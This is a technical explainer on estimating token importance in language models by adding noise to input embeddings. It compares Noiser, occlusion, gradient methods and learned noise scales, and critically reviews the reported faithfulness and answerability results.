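# Estimating token importance by adding noise to input embeddings, and how this relates to SmoothGrad

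## Tokens, embeddings and what an importance score claims

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution or importance score, for its influence on that output. In a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One way to score a token is to add random noise to the vector that represents it inside the model and measure how much the output changes. SmoothGrad also adds random noise to the input, but it averages gradients over the noisy copies instead of measuring output changes. The two procedures look alike but only sometimes measure the same thing.

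Developers want such scores partly to trace errors. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes someone who finds an invented fact in a model's summary and needs to know whether it came from the source document or from the words the model had just written.

### From a prompt to a probability

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which comes from a dataset of factual statements. The expected next word is "basketball".

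A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. Common words such as "plays" usually form one token each, while a rarer name such as "LeBron" may take two. For each token in its fixed vocabulary, the model stores a row of numbers learned in training, called the token's input embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write these rows as a matrix with d columns, so each embedding is a point in d-dimensional space. Looking up the row for each token in the prompt gives a sequence of vectors x = (x₁, …, xₙ).

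From there on the model only does arithmetic. Its layers mix the vectors, and the final vector at the position of "of" yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σᵥ exp(z_v)

The embedding look-up turns discrete tokens into vectors of real numbers. The model's output is a function of these vectors, so one can change them slightly or differentiate the output with respect to them. Noise methods and gradient methods both depend on this.

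### The target output

An attribution method needs a single number to explain, as *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) points out. This number is the target output f(x). For the example prompt, it could be the probability of "basketball", the logarithm of that probability, or the logit. The choice affects the importance scores, even though raising only the logit of "basketball" also raises its probability and log probability.

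Suppose that some change to the token "James" lowers the logit of "basketball" by 2 and leaves every other logit alone. What this does to the probability depends on where the probability stood before:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | −1.99 | −2 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | −1.43 | −2 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | −0.006 | −2 |

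Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point in the other direction, noting that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The last row of the table shows what they call saturation. Once the model is nearly certain, changing the logit has little effect on the probability or its logarithm, so an important token can receive a score close to zero.

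The logit does not saturate in this way, but it has an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so a shift in one logit may mean nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several targets, and when these disagree they put most trust in a logit difference, such as the logit of "basketball" minus that of "football". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found such a disagreement when they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Probability gave more weight than logit difference to the last token of the subject, which would be "James" in the example. This held whether they corrupted the prompt with random noise or by replacing tokens.

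For an answer of several tokens, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, each computed given the prompt and the answer so far. Every generated token also becomes an input for the next one. When Nguyen divided attribution among all tokens, the model's generated tokens received 29% of the total and the user's question 25%. Treating such scores as a measure of the prompt alone will therefore underestimate the prompt's influence.

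### Changing a token or taking the gradient

Once the target is fixed, there are two basic ways to score a token. One is to change the token and measure how f changes. The other is to compute the gradient of f with respect to the token's embedding.

Occlusion is a method of the first kind. It removes or blanks a token and uses the drop in the target output as that token's score. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, write the score as f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0), which means replacing the token's embedding with a vector of zeros and leaving the others unchanged. A prompt of n tokens needs n + 1 runs of the model. Scores can be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, tested sentiment classifiers on film reviews and found that one did better on the phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of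 the summer" after they erased "bonehead".

The gradient is the vector of slopes of f with respect to the coordinates of the input. One forward and one backward pass through the model compute it for all tokens at once, so it takes much less compute than occlusion on a long prompt. But it has d numbers per token, and *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) notes that most uses in language processing call for one score per word. A common way to get a single score is to take the length of the token's gradient vector. Another is gradient × input, the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, ∇ᵢf · xᵢ. This is a linear estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding were set to zero. If f were linear in xᵢ, gradient × input would exactly equal the occlusion score computed with a zero vector.

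Language models are not linear, so the gradient at one point can be a misleading measure of importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, even though changing x to 0 would reduce f from 1 to 0.

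Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. For text, the baseline can be the zero embedding. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in f. With several inputs, the scores likewise add up to f at the input minus f at the baseline, a property called completeness.

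The choice of target affects these scores. Nguyen computed integrated gradients on the open model OLMoE-1B-7B for 120 factual questions, changing only the target, and compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

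The lowest figure is surprising because probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by p(w). At any single input that factor is the same for every token, so plain gradients would rank the tokens identically under both targets. Integrated gradients add up slopes from many points on the line, and p(w) varies between those points, so the totals can rank the tokens differently. A method that averages output changes over many noisy inputs can also reorder tokens between the two targets, whereas occlusion cannot, because it uses only one altered input per token.

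### Why add noise to an embedding

An image pixel can be made slightly darker, but a word such as "James" can only be kept, deleted or replaced, and deleting or replacing it is a large change. Its embedding, however, can be moved by any amount in any direction.

The noise is usually Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate of the embedding gets its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ². The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, is the noise scale. About two thirds of the numbers drawn lie between −σ and σ. The noisy embedding is xᵢ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I), where the identity matrix I means that the coordinates of the noise are independent and have the same variance.

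Noise also removes the need to pick a replacement word. Replacing "LeBron James" with "Lionel Messi" should change the model's answer to a different sport, while replacing it with "Stephen Curry" should leave the answer as "basketball", so the measured importance of the name depends on the substitute. Heimersheim and Nanda, however, prefer carefully matched prompts because choosing the substitute lets the experimenter control what changes and what stays constant. The Messi prompt shows which parts of the computation depend on the athlete, while the sentence remains about a sport. Gaussian noise doesn't offer this control because it perturbs everything the embedding encodes.

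Adding noise to an embedding usually produces a vector that corresponds to no word. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in a high-dimensional space, and a random step from one of them practically never lands on another. Competing methods have the same problem. A zero embedding is normally not a word either, and Nguyen notes that the line used by integrated gradients runs through points that match no real token. When the output drops, it may be because the model has lost useful information, or merely because the input is unlike any in training. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues see the same risk in word substitution and in changes to embeddings, and conclude that the size of the noise needs a bound.

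### Three meanings of importance

A statement such as "the token 'James' is important" can mean at least three different things.

A high importance score can mean that the output is sensitive to small changes in the token's embedding. The gradient measures this sensitivity, but it is a poor guide to what the actual word contributes. If the output f were 3 times one coordinate of the embedding, the slope would always be 3, even when the coordinate was zero and added nothing to the output. Bastings and Filippova therefore distinguish sensitivity from saliency, the effect of the actual input on the prediction. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) also cautions that squared gradients do not directly relate to the amount of evidence for a category.

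Importance can also mean the effect of losing the token. Occlusion measures this effect, but "losing" has to be defined. Deleting "professionally" leaves a prompt that is still good English, while replacing it with a zero vector keeps the sequence length but leaves a blank in the middle. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the position and leaves open which token fills it. Its score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response given the full prompt, divided by its probability when that one token could be anything in the vocabulary. A large value indicates that knowing the token made the response much more likely.

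How much of a token's information the model uses is a separate question. *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses noise to measure how much of a word's information remains in a hidden state, a vector that the network computes on the way to its output. If the embedding can vary widely while the hidden state stays nearly the same, the network has discarded most of what the embedding contained. The paper explicitly distinguishes this quantity from a word's contribution to the final output, and the two can differ. A model might keep precise information about "professionally" through many layers, for use in some later sentence, without the word having any effect on "basketball".

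Adding noise can help answer any of these questions, depending on the size of the noise and what we measure. In the one-variable function above, with the input at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.1 almost never changes the output from 1, which agrees with the zero gradient. Noise with σ = 2 pushes x below 1 in about three draws out of ten and lowers the output each time, which comes closer to measuring what happens when the input is lost.

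There is therefore no particular reason to expect different methods to agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to choices that studies often leave unstated, including the reference point and the distribution of the perturbations, and argues that every attribution method makes such assumptions. The assumptions behind a noise-based score include the noise scale.

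Even with the question settled, a score can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which importance scores reflect what the model uses to produce its output. Bastings and Filippova contrast it with plausibility, the agreement of an explanation with human intuition. For example, a model might answer "basketball" after "professionally plays the sport of" no matter whose name came first. A high score on "LeBron James" would then be plausible, because most readers would say the name points to basketball, but unfaithful, because the model didn't use the name to produce its answer.

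## Adding noise to one token and measuring the change in output

The most direct noise-based score for a token is the average fall in the target output when only that token's embedding is noisy. From here on, T stands for the number of tokens in the prompt and n for the number of noise draws. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the target output f, for example the probability of "basketball", and run the model on the clean prompt to get f(x).
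2. Choose a noise scale σ and draw a noise vector ε.
3. Add ε to the embedding of token i and leave all other embeddings as they are.
4. Run the model on the altered sequence and record the new value of f.
5. Subtract f(x) from this value to get the output change.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are n output changes, and average them. The negative of the average is the output drop, which serves as the token's score.
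7. Do the same for every other token.

In symbols, with εⱼ for the j-th noise draw, the score of token i is

sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ [f(x) − f(x with xᵢ + εⱼ in place of xᵢ)]

This takes nT + 1 runs of the model. A prompt of ten tokens with ten draws per token needs 101 runs, against 11 for occlusion. The runs are independent, so the model can process them in batches. None of them needs a backward pass, which saves memory. Zhao and Shan (2024) claim the same advantage for *ReAGent*, which replaces words instead. Replacing words requires only the model's output probabilities, but adding noise requires access to its embeddings, which a text-only interface doesn't provide.

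### How to measure the change

Suppose that the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt, and that four noise draws on each of two tokens have these effects:

| Noisy token | Probability of "basketball" in four draws | Mean drop | Mean absolute change | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James" | 0.70, 0.85, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| "the" | 0.90, 0.70, 0.88, 0.72 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

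The mean drop for "the" is zero because its rises and falls cancel. By absolute change, "the" matters nearly as much as "James". The signed drop better shows whether the model needs a token for its answer, while the absolute change better shows how strongly the answer depends on the token's exact embedding. Squaring the changes gives more weight to rare large ones. Cancellation is strongest when the noise is small, because f is then almost linear and the noise is about equally likely to raise or lower it by a given amount. The signed average therefore mostly reflects the curvature of f, not its slope.

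These measures all follow a single number. One can also compare the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the noise. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) prefers this for language models because their training objective is to match such a distribution. A common measure is the Hellinger distance,

H(p, p′) = √(½ Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √p′ᵥ)²)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no token in common. If noise leaves "basketball" at 0.6 but moves the remaining 0.4 from "football" to "baseball", the probability of "basketball" has not changed at all, yet the Hellinger distance is 0.63. That is a sensible result for someone who wants to know what the token does to the prediction as a whole. It is misleading for someone who wants to know why the model answered "basketball".

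When a model returns only text, one can still compare samples of its answers. The example code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) collects 40 responses to the original prompt and 40 to a prompt with one word replaced, for example by a synonym. A separate model turns each response into a vector. The score is the energy distance between the two groups, which is twice the average distance between responses from different groups, minus the average distance within the first group and the average distance within the second.

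### Which tokens get the noise, and which noise

Adding noise to one token at a time can underestimate the importance of tokens that carry the same information. If either "LeBron" or "James" is enough to identify the athlete, adding noise to just one of them may barely lower the probability of "basketball", so both may look unimportant. Adding noise to the whole name avoids this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* adds noise to all tokens of the subject together in its experiments on factual recall.

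Adding noise to every embedding at once can show which words of an answer are sensitive to noise, but not which words of the question make them sensitive. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds noise to the embeddings of a question and the model's finished answer, and computes how much the probability of each answer token varies over repeated draws. Each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so one run of the model per draw gives the probabilities for the entire answer.

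In each round, ReAGent replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words that a second language model, RoBERTa, predicts for their positions, and measures the drop in the target's probability. If the probability drops, the scores of the replaced tokens go up and those of the others go down. The rounds stop once the target remains among the model's top three predictions without the 70% of tokens that have the lowest scores. The same scoring method would work with noise in place of RoBERTa's words.

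The amount of noise can also differ between tokens. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) multiplies the noise by the root-mean-square size of each token's vector, so a vector twice as long gets noise twice as large. Using the same σ for every token would disturb short embeddings more, relative to their length, than long ones.

One can draw new noise vectors for each token or reuse one set for all of them. Reusing the set ensures that no token gets a longer noise vector than another by chance. Chance still affects the comparison through the direction of the noise, since a vector that disrupts "James" may not disrupt "sport". Shared noise helps more when comparing the same token across two noise scales or two versions of a model. *Rectified Looped Transformer* uses the same three noise draws for the two architectures it compares.

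Averaging over many inputs also reduces the effect of chance. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* averages each curve over more than 1,000 inputs, and new random numbers shift a curve by less than 0.3%. A score for one token in one prompt has no other inputs to average over, so only averaging over more noise draws can make it more stable.

### Noiser: one scale for all tokens

In the general procedure, the experimenter chooses σ. Noiser, the method of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, derives it from the model's behaviour on each prompt. It multiplies a noise vector z, whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, by a factor k, so k is the noise scale.

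The method first runs the model on the unmodified prompt and records the most likely next token. Then, for each prompt token i, it finds kᵢ, the largest k for which adding the noise k·z to that token's embedding leaves the prediction unchanged. The smallest of these limits, k_min, sets the noise scale for all tokens. Finally, the method adds k_min·z to each token's embedding in turn and scores the token by how much the probability of the original prediction drops.

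Suppose "James" has a limit of 0.05, "sport" 0.08, "LeBron" 0.30 and "the" 0.90. Then k_min is 0.05, the smallest of these. Noise at this scale on "James" might lower the probability of "basketball" from 0.60 to 0.35, just above that of the next candidate, while the same noise on "the" might lower it only to 0.59. The scores would be 0.25 for "James" and 0.01 for "the".

Using the same noise scale for every token makes the scores comparable. If the scales differed, a drop would reflect both how much noise the token received and how much the model depends on it. For example, each token could be given noise at its own limit, the most it can take before the prediction changes. Noise at 0.05 on "James" and at 0.90 on "the" would then both bring "basketball" down to about the level of the next candidate, so the two drops would be nearly equal. The limits would indicate importance instead, and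 methods that learn a noise tolerance for each token use that kind of quantity as the score.

Scores from different prompts remain hard to compare because each prompt has its own k_min. If the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.40 and "football" 0.39, very little noise on any influential token will flip the prediction, so k_min and all the scores are tiny. In a prompt where "basketball" has probability 0.95, the same tokens would receive far more noise and get larger scores.

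### The search for the flipping point

Noiser finds each token's limit by binary search. It tests the midpoint of a range of noise scales, then continues in the upper half if the prediction stays the same and in the lower half if it changes. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use 10 steps and report an accuracy of about 0.001. Ten halvings divide a range by 1,024, so this accuracy implies that the search covers scales from 0 to 1 and that no token can get a limit above 1. This cap does not affect k_min as long as noise on at least one token changes the prediction at a scale below 1.

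Binary search is correct only if there is a single flipping point, with the prediction unchanged below it and different above it. A neural network doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that, as the noise on "sport" grows, the prediction changes to "football" at k = 0.2, returns to "basketball" at 0.4 and changes for good at 0.6. The prediction is "basketball" at the first test, k = 0.5, so the search never tests lower scales and ends at 0.6. If another token then sets k_min at 0.3, noise on "sport" at that scale will still change the prediction.

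A slower search avoids this error. Captum, a library for interpreting PyTorch models, has a function that offers both kinds of search for finding the smallest disturbance that changes a prediction. Its linear search tries each level from the lowest up and stops at the first change. At a resolution of 0.001, that could take 1,000 runs per token instead of 10. The function draws new noise every time, so it also allows several attempts at each level, since any single draw could happen to leave the prediction intact. Noiser instead keeps the direction of z fixed during a search and changes only its length.

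Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use 10 noise vectors per prompt but don't specify whether they repeat the search for each one. Zhao and Shan report that prompts average 36 tokens in one of the datasets that both papers use. With a separate search for each noise vector, a prompt of that length takes 3,600 runs to find the limits and 361 more to compute the scores. Using one search for all ten vectors would reduce the total to 721 runs, compared with 37 for occlusion. But it would also weaken the method's rationale, because a scale that preserves the prediction for one noise vector may not preserve it for the other nine.

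### Results on six models

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on two models each from the Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Two of their three datasets were Known, which contains 1,208 factual prompts such as the one about LeBron James, and LongRA, which contains 573 prompts whose answer depends on a word far back in the text. In one LongRA prompt, a traveller lands in Japan, an unrelated sentence about a dream follows, and the model has to name the capital. From both datasets, they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, which left 661 to 875 from Known and 140 to 209 from LongRA.

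For the third dataset, the model has to continue a text for 10 tokens. The paper calls this dataset WikiBio, a collection of biographies, but the paper's example is about a video game. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also call the dataset "wikitext" in their published software, so the texts may come from a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

The measure of faithfulness combines two tests from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). The comprehensiveness test sets each coordinate of a token's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the token's importance score. Tokens with high scores lose the most coordinates, so the output should change a lot. The sufficiency test instead keeps each coordinate with that probability, so tokens with high scores keep the most and the output should change little. Zhao and Shan adapted both tests to text generation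 by using the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues divide each test's result by the result for random importance scores, take the logarithms and add them, so a method that does no better than random gets 0.

| Method | Known | LongRA | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.52 | 2.58 | 1.89 |
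| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Attention in the last layer | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The figures are averages over the six models. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The other baselines were two variants of integrated gradients, a second attention method and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered prompts. On Known, all four scored below gradient × input. The nine baselines included neither ReAGent nor SmoothGrad. Without SmoothGrad, the experiment cannot show whether measuring output drops under noise works better than averaging gradients under noise.

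About two thirds of Noiser's lead over gradient × input on Known comes from the comprehensiveness test, where Noiser averages 1.50 and gradient × input 0.70. On sufficiency, Noiser averages 0.31 and gradient × input −0.11, but occlusion averages 0.27 and is ahead of Noiser on five of the six models. For Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, Noiser's sufficiency is slightly below that of random scores. Noiser is therefore much better than gradient × input at finding tokens whose removal changes the output, but hardly better than occlusion at finding tokens that preserve it. Even the lead on comprehensiveness may partly reflect the size of Noiser's scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that both tests can favour a method merely because its scores are higher on average.

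The published LongRA averages for the baselines are unreliable because of what looks like a copying error in the scores. Eight of the nine baselines have the same score, to four decimal places, for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Identical results are not credible, because the two models differ in size and answered different numbers of prompts correctly (209 and 148). Without either Gemma model, Noiser still ranks first on LongRA with an average of 4.99, and occlusion is second with 2.79. Integrated gradients moves up from fifth to third, ahead of DeepLIFT and gradient × input.

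### How much the scale matters

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also ran Noiser on Known with other noise scales:

| Noise scale | Average of six models | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest limit, k_min | 1.81 | 1.44 | 2.18 | 1.81 |
| 1 / expected length of z | 1.72 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 1.45 |
| Random k | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| Each token's own limit | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.84 | 0.98 |
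| 1 / expected largest coordinate of z | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Largest limit, k_max | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.97 |
| k = 1 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 0.97 |

The scale in the second row needs no search. The expected length of a noise vector with d coordinates is about √d, so dividing by √d makes the noise about length 1 for every model, whatever the size of its embeddings. For an embedding with 4,096 coordinates, k is 1/64, or about 0.016. This scale did better than k_min on both Gemma models and worse on the other four. The paper gives no margins of error, so the difference of 0.09 between the averages is weak evidence that the search is worth the extra runs. For a prompt of 36 tokens and 10 draws, the fixed scale takes 361 runs, compared with 3,961 when the search is repeated for every draw.

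Dividing by the expected largest coordinate, about √(2 ln d), leaves much more noise. With 4,096 coordinates, k is about 0.25, and the result is no better than with k = 1. Noise of this size probably already erases most of what the embedding encodes, so adding more changes little. The procedure then resembles occlusion with a random vector instead of a zero vector.

Even so, noise with k = 1 scores 1.09 on Known, well above the best baseline's 0.59. Limiting the noise therefore explains the increase from 1.09 to 1.81, but not why Noiser already beats the other methods at k = 1. Part of the reason could be how the faithfulness tests respond to the overall size of Noiser's scores.

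The scores for k_max and k = 1 differ by less than 0.01 on every model, which is consistent with a search that stops at 1. In most prompts, at least one token, perhaps "the" or "of", probably tolerates the maximum, so k_max is 1.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues say k_min succeeds because it leaves the prediction unchanged, and that it is the only setting guaranteed to do so. But by their own definition, adding noise at each token's own limit also leaves the prediction unchanged, and that setting averages only 1.17, so preserving the prediction is evidently not enough. The two settings that do well both add the same small amount of noise to every token.

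### Answerability

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues added their own test, answerability, which checks whether the highest-scoring words are enough for another model to work out the answer. They add up the token scores in each word, give the top half of the words to a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ask it to complete the missing prompt in one word. For example, the judge should easily answer "basketball" when given "LeBron", "James" and "sport", but it could only guess when given "the", "of" and "plays".

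The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which the judge gives the right answer. On Known, occlusion reaches 51%, Noiser 45% and LIME 39%. When the correct word only has to be among the judge's top five guesses, the rates are 63%, 60% and 53%. The experimenters also remove the lowest-scoring tokens one by one until the judge fails. Occlusion again does best, keeping the answer correct with the smallest share of the prompt. LIME and Noiser need larger shares, which are close to each other.

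A second measure, the answerability score, adds up the importance scores of the selected words in the prompts that the judge got right. Noiser scores 0.44 and occlusion 0.36. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues see this as a strength of Noiser, because it puts more weight on the words that matter. But the answerability score also depends on how unevenly a method spreads its importance scores. Squaring every positive score and rescaling the total to 1 would not change the ranking of the words or the judge's answers, but it would raise the answerability score because more of the total would fall on the top half. The rate is therefore the better basis for comparing methods, and occlusion does better on it.

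Neither figure measures faithfulness, because the model that Noiser explains takes no part in the test after making its prediction. The judge, which is at least seven times as large, can answer "basketball" from the name "LeBron James" even if the smaller model ignored that name. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues therefore class answerability as a measure of plausibility and present it as an automatic substitute for human ratings.

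## Learning how much noise each token tolerates

One can fix how far a hidden state may move and find how much noise each token's embedding can take within that limit, rather than fix the noise and measure the change in output. Important tokens tolerate little noise. Noiser finds a similar limit for one token at a time by searching for the flipping point, where the predicted word changes. Guan and colleagues introduced the hidden-state method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. They learn the noise scales of all the words in a sentence together.

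### The objective

Let x be the embeddings of a sentence and s = Φ(x) the hidden state at a chosen layer. Each word i has its own noise scale σᵢ, and all words receive noise at once, which gives the noisy sentence x̃. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the noise scales, to minimise

L(σ) = Σᵢ (−log σᵢ) + (1/(dλ)) · E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S²

where E stands for the average over noise draws and d for the number of coordinates in an embedding.

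The first term falls as the noise grows. Because of the logarithm, doubling a word's noise scale σᵢ lowers this term by log 2, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 1 to 2. Minimizing this term alone would make every σᵢ grow without limit.

The second term penalises the squared distance between the hidden states with and without noise. On its own, it would push every σᵢ to zero. Dividing by σ_S², the variance of the hidden state, keeps a layer from being penalised more just because its values are larger. The constant λ balances the two terms, and a larger λ allows more noise.

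Guan and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "It is very funny!". The embedding of "It" can change a lot without affecting the hidden state, so σ₁ is large, but the embedding of "funny" cannot, so σ₄ is small. They also say that "very" tolerates a lot of noise. The example sketches how the loss works and includes no measured values.

If the hidden state responded linearly to the noise, one could solve for the minimum by hand. Let gᵢ² be the sum of the squared slopes of all coordinates of s with respect to all coordinates of xᵢ. Noise on word i then adds σᵢ²gᵢ² to the average squared distance, and setting the derivative of L to zero gives

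σᵢ = σ_S · √(dλ/2) / gᵢ

If the hidden state is ten times as sensitive to one word as to another, the first word tolerates a tenth as much noise. For small noise, the method therefore ranks words in exactly the same order as the size of the hidden state's gradient. The rankings can differ only when the noise is large enough for the network's curvature to matter.

### From noise scales to discarded information

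Entropy measures uncertainty and is the average of −log p. For one coordinate ε of the noise,

−log p(ε) = ½ log(2πσᵢ²) + ε²/(2σᵢ²)

The average of ε² is σᵢ², so the last part averages ½, and the entropy of one coordinate is ½ log(2πe) + log σᵢ. The coordinates are independent, so their entropies add up:

H = (d/2) log(2πe) + d log σᵢ

The paper uses the symbol K for d. Only log σᵢ can vary, so minimising the first term of the loss is the same as maximising the entropy of the noise.

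The learned noise is related to information through the identity MI(X; S) = H(X) − H(X|S), where X is the input and S is the hidden state. The mutual information MI(X; S) is the amount of information the hidden state contains about the input. H(X) does not depend on the network, and H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the hidden state is known. Guan and colleagues call H(X|S) the information that the layer discards. Computing it exactly would require the probability of every possible input given the hidden state, so they use the learned noise as a substitute. If many noisy versions of a word lead to almost the same state, it is hard to tell from the state which of them was the input.

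The score measures how precisely the hidden state determines a point in embedding space, rather than how many bits of information it holds about which word was there. Doubling σᵢ for an embedding with 768 coordinates adds 768 bits to the entropy, while identifying one word out of 30,000 takes at most 15. As long as the noise is too small for a word to be mistaken for its neighbours, the state may still identify the word perfectly.

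### Experiments on text models

Guan and colleagues first tested the method on a task with a known solution. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, to reverse random sequences of the letters a, b, c and d. It reached 81.21% accuracy on test data. The learned noise scales showed a clear reverse pattern, with the last hidden layer at each step mainly encoding the letters just written and the matching part of the input, which contains the next letter to write. Gradients and a perturbation method from image research showed the same pattern less clearly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, showed no clear pattern.

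They then compared layers in a four-layer LSTM trained on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. By their measure, information about the words decreased steadily from layer to layer, whereas gradients showed no consistent trend. A valid measure should show a steady decrease, because a layer cannot recover information about the input that the previous layer has lost.

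The main study covered BERT, a smaller Transformer, an LSTM and a CNN (a network that detects short runs of words). Only BERT was pre-trained on a large body of text. The tasks were SST-2, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) and QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing). CoLA scores are Matthews correlations, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

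| Model | SST-2, accuracy | CoLA, correlation | QQP, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | 0.61 | 91.3% |
| Transformer | 82.5% | 0.16 | 76.4% |
| LSTM | 84.9% | 0.13 | 86.6% |
| CNN | 82.0% | 0.10 | 81.0% |

In 100 sentences from SST-2, the words BERT's last layer retained most were meaningful ones such as "film", "little" and "comedy". The other models often retained "and", "the" and "a". The LSTM and the CNN tended to use consecutive words, while BERT and the Transformer used several separate segments. In a review praising a film's charm, BERT discarded "to" and "it" in early layers and kept "charm" and "memorable" through the last layer, but the LSTM lost "memorable".

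Guan and colleagues conclude that BERT performs well because it discards meaningless words early. Their comparison cannot establish this, since BERT also differs from the other models in size and pre-training. They call their explanations the most faithful, but their evidence is a set of heat maps, with no numerical score for how well any method matches what the models use.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this approach numerically on images in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, learning a noise scale for each pixel of bird photographs. When they removed the least important pixels first, the classifier's accuracy fell more slowly than when gradients, gradient × input or two other methods ranked the pixels. Their scores also located the bird better. On one network, the recall of pixels inside the bird's bounding box was 0.578, against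 0.507 for the next best method. The recall result is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, because people drew the boxes.

### Independent words and equal noise in all directions

The method assumes that words are independent given the hidden state. Suppose the state recorded only the sum of two embeddings. Adding 5 to a coordinate of one and subtracting 5 from the same coordinate of the other would leave the sum unchanged, so many pairs of embeddings would produce the same state. But noise added independently to each embedding would generally change the sum, so the learned noise scales would stay small and the method would greatly underestimate how much information the state discards.

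Redundant inputs cause the opposite error. Ma and colleagues give the example of a white pixel in an image of a white wall. If the network gives that pixel zero weight, any amount of noise can be added to it without changing the hidden state, so it counts as completely discarded even though its colour can be inferred from its neighbours. They therefore add a second measure, for which they train another network to reconstruct the image from the hidden state.

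The noise on a word also has the same scale in every direction. A hidden state might depend on just one direction of a 768-dimensional embedding, for example one that separates positive from negative words. The other 767 directions could take any amount of noise, but because they share one scale, the sensitive direction limits the noise in all of them. In the linear case, this word would get the same σᵢ as a word that affects the hidden state in all 768 directions, with a slope 28 times smaller in each.

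This undermines one of the paper's analyses. Guan and colleagues examine which attributes of the word "unhappiness" each layer uses, such as "negative emotion" or "noun". For each attribute, they compare the log-probability of "unhappiness" given the hidden state with the average for other words that share the attribute. With the learned Gaussian noise, the difference equals the average squared distance from the embedding of "unhappiness" to those words' embeddings, divided by 2σᵢ². Only σᵢ changes between layers, so the ranking of attributes depends only on the input embeddings and is the same in every layer. The paper finds that three of the four models rely most on "negative emotion", but this result reflects their input embeddings rather than what their layers use.

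### How far the state may move

In the linear case, quadrupling λ doubles every σᵢ and leaves the ranking of words unchanged. In a real network, the ranking can change too, because different amounts of noise reach regions where the network's function curves differently.

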